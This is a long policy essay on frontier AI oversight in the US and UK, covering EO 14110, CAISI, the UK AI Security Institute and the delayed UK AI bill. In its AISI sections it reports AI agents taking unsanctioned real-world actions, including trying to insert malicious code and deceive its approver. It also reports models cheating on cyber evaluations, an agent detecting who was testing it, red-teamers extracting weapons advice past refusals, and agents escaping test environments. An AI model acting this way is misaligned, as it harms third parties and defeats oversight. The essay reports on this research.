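An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 legally required companies training the largest AI models in the United States to tell the federal government about them. The requirement was in force for about a year and ended when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The federal testing body that Biden's officials set up in the same period still exists under a different name.

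### From voluntary commitments to an order

On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after Vice President Kamala Harris had called AI executives to the White House, seven companies made public promises there: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to share information about risks, develop ways to label AI-generated content, and have both insiders and outsiders test their models before release. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments had no deadlines or penalties, and each company could decide how much outside testing was enough.

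Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, 101 days after the first promises. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented it as building on the 15 companies' commitments. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 applied directly to companies. It required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when they trained one and to share their safety test results, as the law firm Jones Day explained in *President Biden Issues Executive Order* (2023).

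The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A company with 20,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶. No publicly known model had used that many operations when Biden signed the order. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at roughly a fifth of that number. The duty therefore applied to the models the richest companies were planning next and not to those of start-ups, which makes the order a poor example of entry-barrier capture.

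Biden relied for his legal power over companies on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president prioritise defence orders and collect information from industry. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that he had stretched the act too far. She wrote that Congress meant it to secure tangible goods in a crisis, and that Biden was using it to gather information about a technology whose dangers were largely speculative. She doubted that the order would survive in court.

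Mehra's argument would have been very strong against a system of licences, but it is weaker against a duty to report. The act also lets the president require reports for studies of what an industry can do, under a clause that Mehra herself quotes and that the Commerce Department had used for decades to survey manufacturers. No court settled the question while the order was in force.

The order also gave agencies more than a hundred tasks with deadlines. On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due by then on schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, independently checked only 13 management and staffing requirements that were due by March 2024. It found that agencies had carried out all of them.

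Agencies sometimes met a deadline without completing the work. Commerce began collecting information from developers in early 2024, and in September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### One day in January 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it, in a directive that cancelled many of Biden's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the directive as Executive Order 14148. Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and suspend or revise whatever conflicted with his own policy.

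Much of the agencies' work outlived the order, but the reporting duty, the only part that bound frontier developers, ended. NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, published in July 2024, stayed available to any company. The National Science Foundation continued a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, but kept the requirement that each large agency have a chief AI officer.

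Washington acted quickly at first, contrary to the complaint that it is always too slow. Biden signed the executive order eleven months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the deadline for the reporting duty came 90 days later. But he moved that fast by using an executive order, which is easier to undo than a law. For more than 22 months, from the order's revocation to early December 2026, no federal law placed a general duty on frontier developers to report their training runs or submit their models for testing.

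The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order and then won the election, which is enough to explain the revocation. Many conservatives had their own objections to the order, including to the part that RAND, a think tank, reportedly played in drafting it. There is some reason to suspect industry influence, because several prominent technology investors disliked the order and backed Trump's campaign. But the leading AI companies had volunteered to do much of what the order called for.

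### From safety institute to CAISI

Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Commerce placed it inside NIST, so its existence did not depend on the order. In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not provide for publication of the results. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published a joint report on each.

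In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries and look for hidden vulnerabilities in the foreign ones.

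This rationale is partly reasonable. A small technical office probably does better work on a few measurable dangers than on every social effect of AI, and somebody in government needs to know how good Chinese models are. But Lutnick's complaint about limits is hard to reconcile with the institute's standards, which were voluntary and could not have limited anybody.

Critics saw the change as a retreat from safety and a favor to the industry. The new name dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. That phrase is weak evidence of capture, because Biden had used almost the same words in October 2024, in a national security memorandum that made the old institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing. The critics have better support in Lutnick's instruction that CAISI guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation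 of American technologies by foreign governments". The people who measure the risks of American models thus also had to help protect those models from foreign rules. If they found a serious danger in an American product, foreign regulators could use the finding to justify the rules CAISI was supposed to resist.

The testing itself seems to have changed less than the official language. The 2024 reports had already covered biology and cyberattacks, and two sources told Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that the center was still testing frontier models in July 2026 as it had since the Biden years. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on AI safety.)

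### What a testing agreement gives the government

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The announced agreements now covered five companies, but not Meta, which also develops frontier models.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let government evaluators examine models before and after public release. Companies often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that normally refuses to help design a weapon may still be able to, and its refusals would hide what someone could extract by defeating the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where specialists from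 other agencies can use secret knowledge about weapons and hacking.

No federal statute gives the government this kind of access. AP compares the center with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards. That agency can buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's consent. CAISI could likewise test a released model as an ordinary customer, but it needs the developer's help to examine an unreleased model or to see what a model can do without its safeguards.

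CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a launch, fix a fault or stay in the programme. NIST describes the product changes that follow testing as "voluntary". A company that expects bad results could give the testers less time, though there is no public evidence that any company has done this.

By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many it had published, and only a handful are easy to find. They include the two joint reports of 2024 and assessments of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. Keeping some results secret is reasonable, since a detailed report on how to get weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to cause harm. But a short summary of what the center tested, and whether the company fixed the problems, would carry much less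 risk. Without one, outsiders cannot judge whether the testers are strict.

In June the center largely stopped publishing. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had ordered the halt. He supported the administration's focus on security but asked it to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

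The halt was only partial. In July, CAISI and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, cited this assessment in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He complained that CAISI's latest work on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which Trump had told it to study in his AI plan. In November, AP was still reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

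The halt was more likely a response to national security concerns, which the Journal's headline gave as the background, than a favour to American companies, unless it turns out that a company asked for silence. American companies no longer risk an embarrassing government report, but they also lost useful publicity about the faults of Chinese rivals. The reports on individual models published after 2024 had mostly been about those rivals.

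### A small budget and three leaders in a year

A $10 million loan from a federal technology modernisation fund, spread over two years, raised CAISI's 2026 funding from its usual $10 million to about $15 million, according to Transformer. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much funding as CAISI, while AP puts it at about eight times. If AP left out the loan, that would explain most of the difference. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI employed a few dozen people, some of whom have since left.

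The staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who led work on model alignment at OpenAI and now heads AI safety at the centre. But an office this size has to choose which models and dangers to study, and five companies release new models faster than it can examine them in depth.

The center's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*)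 and still held both jobs on 8 November, according to AP.

By then the White House was running part of the center more directly. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a 12 October report by The Information, three unnamed senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier.

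### Who influences the testing

Several of the center's senior people have had ties to frontier companies, which supports the charge of a revolving door. Christiano came from OpenAI, Burns from Anthropic, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after she left the government in early 2025. But when the White House overruled the center's choice of director, the candidate's link to a frontier company seems to have counted against him. Political loyalty apparently mattered more than sympathy with the industry, or at least with that part of it.

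The center also relies on companies to build some of its tests. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best answered roughly 67 percent correctly, and models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

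Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so a company nearly half-owned by a frontier developer helped write a government test for frontier models. That is a conflict of interest, but the known details are fairly reassuring. According to Scale, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and the company kept the questions secret so that developers could not train on them. The results also don't make the industry look good. The greater risk is that the government will come to depend on outside companies for its tests. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cared about, but an agency that buys all its tests may eventually lose the ability to tell good ones from bad.

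The best evidence that companies weakened federal testing comes from the drafting of Trump's order of 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House abandoned that version in May after weeks of internal conflict. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow their releases. Under the final text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The text also states that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

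Corrosive capture is plausible here because the companies made a specific request and the government moved in the direction they wanted between two drafts. It isn't proven, because some of Trump's advisers opposed regulation on principle and might have won the argument without lobbying. A mandatory version would also have needed a legal basis, and Trump's lawyers would have found it awkward to use the Defense Production Act after years of Republican criticism of Biden's use of it. Two members of the House introduced a bill in November that would make reviews mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

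The June order also reduced CAISI's importance. It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber abilities. NIST is only one of the bodies that the agencies in charge must consult. In principle this could make testing more independent of the companies, since the NSA has its own money and expertise and isn't the industry's contact point. But the NSA works largely in secret, and the companies still decide whether to take part.

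CAISI already had little influence when the administration imposed export controls in mid-2026 on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which had advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had to suspend access. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question only days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. According to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect.

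## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does roughly the same job for the British government as CAISI does for the American one, but it has far more money and steadier political support. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to examine an unreleased model without the developer's agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a leading model without letting AISI test it first.

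### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with £100 million and a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as its chair. On 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that he would set up a permanent institute. According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, he justified the institute by saying that only the companies that built the models were testing them. He also said the government would not rush to regulate something it did not yet fully understand, and would learn to test the models first. Companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models, according to The Courier's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*.

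Sunak was responding to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that early on nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to regulate it well. Setting up a testing body was sensible because it produces some of the missing knowledge, but it put no new legal duty on the companies.

The taskforce hired quickly. In its first 11 weeks, up to early September 2023, it recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. By the end of October it had tripled the capacity of its research team. The institute took on 23 more researchers by early February 2024 and had more than 30 technical staff by late May, according to the AI Security Institute's progress reports. It had begun pre-deployment testing by February, less than eight months after the taskforce started work. This suggests that the British state can move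 fast when it needs only money, staff and the companies' goodwill.

AISI calls itself a start-up inside government, designed to combine the state's authority with the expertise and speed of a private company. The main practical reason is recruitment. People who can test a frontier model can usually earn far more at the company that built it, and ordinary civil service hiring is slow. AISI could offer them well-known colleagues, a lot of computing power and an early look at models that no university would see. Many still took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026.

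### A new name in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias or discrimination. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected this focus, and added fraud and child sexual abuse to the list of risks.

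Computing reported in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech, but that Kyle said its work "won't change". Both can be true only if the institute had been doing little on those subjects, although Sunak's 2023 speech had listed bias and misinformation among the risks it would examine.

The AI Security Institute continued some research on social effects. Since the change, it has published studies of how chatbots inform voters, how models persuade people and why they flatter their users. The clearest loss was its public commitment to look for bias and discrimination, which a person applying for a job or a loan is much more likely to encounter than a biological weapon.

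The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It argued that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI just as the companies were moving into that market, even though the models have security weaknesses. Other critics thought "security" too narrow a word for the harms AI can do, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

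Kyle also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", which made some critics suspect a favour to the industry. The companies could expect fewer awkward findings about discrimination, but nobody has shown that they asked for the change, and ministers had another motive. Trump had returned to office less than four weeks earlier, with officials who regarded work on bias and misinformation as censorship. Lutnick made much the same complaint about censorship when he renamed the American institute in June. The British institute also kept the tests that matter most to frontier developers, on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

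### Money and computers

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Other published figures are larger because they cover longer periods. Mint's column gives £240 million for 2025, but that is more than three and a half times the annual figure, so it is almost certainly a multi-year settlement. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, gives a total of £360 million in government backing.

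On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this funding, although it specifies three years for a smaller grant to another institute. Spread over three years, £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 percent, to £106 million. Over five years, the increase would be a little more than a third.

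The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in two national programmes, which it shares with other researchers. This sum is the value of the computing, not money AISI can spend. The access matters because an agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself over many steps) often solves harder problems when it has more computing power. AISI has found that raising the usual computing limits changes how capable a model appears, so a tester with too little computing may report that a model can't do something when it can.

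### How a test works

AISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers that let it examine their models before release. For some tests, developers also let AISI switch off a model's safety filters, for the same reason that they give CAISI models with reduced safeguards.

The testers then give the model tasks in a few areas of serious risk. They measure its hacking ability by placing an agent in a simulated computer network and asking it to find a protected piece of data. A separate team attacks the model's safeguards. The New York Times watched four members of that team get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot that had at first refused. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

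AISI's researchers study transcripts of an agent's actions to see how it reached its answer, because test scores alone can mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Three months earlier, an agent it had placed in an isolated test environment worked out which organisation was running the test. A model that can do this might behave better in a test than it would for a customer.

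AISI then sends its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. AISI cannot require a fix or postpone a launch. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, told the Times that companies strengthen their systems through this process. AISI may also share results with its American counterpart, as it did after testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

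For a long time, AISI published little about individual models. By January 2026 it had issued detailed performance evaluations of only two, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It had also published results for 22 models without naming them. About 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards had produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, about one for every 29 attempts, and every model had failed at least once. The results showed the public that none of these safeguards were reliable, but a hospital choosing between two products could not use them to tell which was safer.

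AISI named more models in 2026, and did so faster. In April it published its findings on Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model capable of hacking, six days after the company announced the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that British and American testers use different methods. The complaint is fair, because results from different tests are hard to compare, but a company can also conveniently use it to answer any result it dislikes.

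### Staff from the laboratories

AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Jade Leung gave up her two full-time posts, as chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser, for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became AISI's vice-chair. The government had not named a new adviser when it announced the move.

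Leung's two jobs gave the testers a direct route to the prime minister, which a small research body would normally struggle to get. They also made one person responsible for both producing technical evidence and advising on what to do about it. As adviser, she also worked on economic growth, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. She was helping to attract AI investment while helping to run the body that looked for dangers in the investors' products. Nothing suggests that she softened a finding, but the government should have given the jobs to two people if it wanted its testers to look independent.

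Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits AISI quite well. Many testers used to work with the people whose models they examine, and some may hope to go back. AISI sells nothing, so Mint's columnist is fair to say that the institute has no commercial conflicts of interest, but individual employees may still have them.

The same column also contains some evidence against capture. AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements but privately express concern about new models, and many want the government to intervene more. If that is right, they have brought the outlook of the laboratories' safety researchers, who are often more worried than their employers' lobbyists. That outlook can still influence the agenda. When Sunak announced the institute, experts quoted by Computer Weekly complained that the government was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms AI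 was already causing. A testing body full of people who joined the field because they feared catastrophe is unlikely to correct that by itself.

AISI also works with the companies it tests. It has done research on data poisoning with Anthropic, expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and begun a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Even without being paid, a researcher who depends on a company for data and co-authors has something to lose by offending it. Accountants had a similar problem when they sold consulting to firms whose books they audited. The government has accepted more direct help for its separate AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the Treasury is putting in.

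### Findings that embarrassed developers

AISI's strongest answer to these suspicions is what it published about Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains what they found. AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

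In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve the code. The attempt failed because that person was careful. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but warned that several cases had come close to causing it.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and Sol in one of 35. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave for ordinary customers, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. The runs were also not independent, since some agents reused material that earlier agents had left online. AISI was also unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

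AISI admits its own mistakes in the report. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no system for monitoring them as they worked. In some runs, a badly configured task made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. The misconduct began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI has since tightened its controls and said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

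Neither company disputed the main findings. OpenAI pointed out that only two of the actions involved its model and that the instructions had listed several systems as off limits. Anthropic later called its model's behaviour severe (Arghire 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). AISI's disclosure of the incident is only moderate evidence of its independence. Outsiders had seen the malicious code and AISI had to notify the people affected, so it would have struggled to keep the incident quiet even if it had wanted to protect the developers.

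The second report is better evidence, because AISI could have kept it private. On 28 September, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Astra did so in a minority of cases even when the task's limits were explicit, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group. No real system was at risk this time.

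OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had claimed the opposite, that Astra was generally better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI was describing a broad set of its own tests and AISI was describing a particular kind of scenario that gave the model an opportunity to attack. But anyone relying on OpenAI's summary would have had no reason to expect AISI's result. This kind of gap is why Sunak said that companies should not mark their own homework. AISI had tested Astra before its release, but it published this report more than three weeks afterwards and had no power to delay the launch.

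### Access that others can withdraw

AISI was losing access to new models while it prepared the Astra report. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. American testers got access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the Commons business committee that Anthropic had not shared the model with any organisation outside the United States.

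Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their latest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

There is no evidence that Anthropic excluded AISI to punish it for the August report, which had appeared only weeks before. The known facts better fit the explanation that Anthropic was responding to the White House's reported request, since it excluded every foreign organisation and the request also covered OpenAI. The dispute didn't stop AISI from publishing its criticism of Astra six days after the two companies launched the models in question.

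On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, treated this as a reversal by Washington and cited a claim in The Telegraph that Narayan had lobbied for it. When Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

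In September, the pressure on voluntary testing seems to have come mainly from a foreign government, whereas the usual worry is that a company will withdraw when it dislikes the results. A British law requiring access would work reasonably well against a reluctant company, which would have to comply or give up selling the model in Britain. It would work less well against a White House request, because the company would then have to disobey one government or the other.

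### Should the tester also be the regulator?

In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The July incident had raised doubts about the safety of its testing. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and acknowledged that work remained. But its critics in Parliament were more concerned that it lacked power. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, had pointed out that AISI has no statutory powers and that no British regulator can stop the release of a dangerous model.

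Narayan said in August that he would look at compulsory testing if it seemed necessary, and in October he promised in a speech to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies technology and society, told ITPro that the October announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

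One way to give AISI more force would be to make it the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed this because AISI already has the technical expertise. A new body would have to recruit from the same small group of people, and might rely on AISI's judgment anyway. By October 2025, ministers had shown little interest. Asked that month whether AISI would receive binding regulatory functions, the government described it as a research body and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them.

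The Commons business committee disagreed in November 2026 and recommended a regulator separate from AISI. Under its plan, ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

There are good reasons to keep testing separate from regulation. Companies now show AISI unfinished models, let it remove their safeguards and discuss unfixed faults. If AISI could also fine them or block a launch, they would probably be much more guarded, and their lawyers would want to approve every exchange. Scientists should also be free to report uncertain results, while a regulator needs findings that will survive a legal challenge. A body that did both might avoid difficult questions whose answers it could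 not defend in court.

The July incident is another reason to have a separate regulator. AISI was running the kind of high-risk test that the committee wants a regulator to be able to pause, and when the test went wrong, AISI investigated itself. A separate regulator could have examined what both the developers and the testers had done.

A regulator separate from AISI would be easy for the companies to mislead if it had no experts of its own, so it would need some technical staff and a right to see AISI's evidence. Parliament could also give AISI a legal right of access to models while leaving fines and bans to the regulator. AISI would then depend less on the companies' goodwill, although the companies would still have reason to be careful about what they volunteered.

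## The UK's promised law on frontier AI

A law could give AISI a legal right to the access that Anthropic was free to refuse in September 2026. Before winning the July 2024 general election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. By early December 2026, its ministers had not introduced a bill to create them or said when they would.

### From the white paper to the King's Speech

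In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, in which it chose not to create an AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. Ministers wanted flexibility and feared discouraging innovation. Lawyers writing at the time wondered whether some problems would fall outside every regulator's remit, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

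The white paper did mention one possible law, which would have required regulators, but not AI companies, to have "due regard" to the principles. The Commons science committee asked for a short bill of this kind in August 2023, but the King's Speech that November did not include one. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, warned that this was probably the last chance to legislate before 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions*).

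In February 2024 the Conservative government moved closer to regulating the developers themselves, saying it would consider binding requirements for the most powerful systems. It thought voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk", Computer Weekly reported. But it would legislate only when "confident that it is the right thing to do", according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. By the middle of 2024 the science committee had asked the government to say what would trigger a law, such as a level of model performance or computing power. The committee was also concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the new institute test their models before release, UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reported, which would mean that voluntary measures were already failing in places.

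Labour's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new government said more vaguely that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of bills did not include one on AI. One lawyer quoted in Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* still thought a law might be in force by 2026.

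### Two years of postponements

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make AI companies' voluntary testing commitments binding. A draft bill was due by the end of 2024 but never appeared. A consultation that the government had signalled for autumn 2025 did not appear either, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a spring 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly by a campaigner for an AI law.

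Ministers said less and less about the bill. When Narayan (2026) was asked for its timetable in January 2026, he replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions". The next session opened on 13 May with a King's Speech that announced 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but no AI bill. The closest was a bill on regulation and growth, which would let businesses try out new products, including AI, where existing rules slow them down (Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026)). It would therefore loosen rules for companies that use AI without adding any for frontier developers.

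This did not change when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. On 7 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of several test environments, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed new money, security guidance and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill among the government's measures, but no bill on frontier AI. The cyber bill makes hospitals, energy companies and data centres defend their systems and report serious attacks. It therefore regulates organisations that a dangerous model might harm, but the model's developer still has no duty to let anyone test it.

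In the same statement, Narayan cited a finding by the government's own testers at AISI that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate, which covers only this one skill, the tasks would have become about 24 times as long in the 23 months after the draft bill was due.

On 30 November Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). He announced an AI cabinet committee and a plan for an international "Manchester Compact". The only bill in 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, was again the one on cyber security.

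One bill on advanced AI did reach Parliament in 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban AI systems capable of seriously damaging British security by overpowering or evading the authorities, and would restrict the resources needed to build them. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government refused to support the bill but said it was "exploring" narrower measures. The Commons listed the bill's second reading for 13 November. Backbench bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would go little further without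 the government's backing.

### Two committees ask for a bill

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a wide-ranging AI bill on 14 September. Its main complaint was that British law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, so responsibility falls on the user rather than the designer (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). It wanted a single AI regulator and heavier duties for riskier systems. It also wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

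The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November is more useful for judging frontier AI policy because it identifies ten gaps in the government's powers. AISI's voluntary arrangements partly fill some of them.

| Gap identified by the committee | What AISI's voluntary arrangements provide |
|---|---|
| **Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk** | Evidence about risks, but each company sets its own limits |
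| **Legal power to get access to models** | Access to most leading models, as long as the developer agrees |
| **Independent verification of safety claims** | Checks on some claims, though no company has to prove a claim to AISI |
| **Controls on training, internal use and containment** | Advice and joint research, but no controls |
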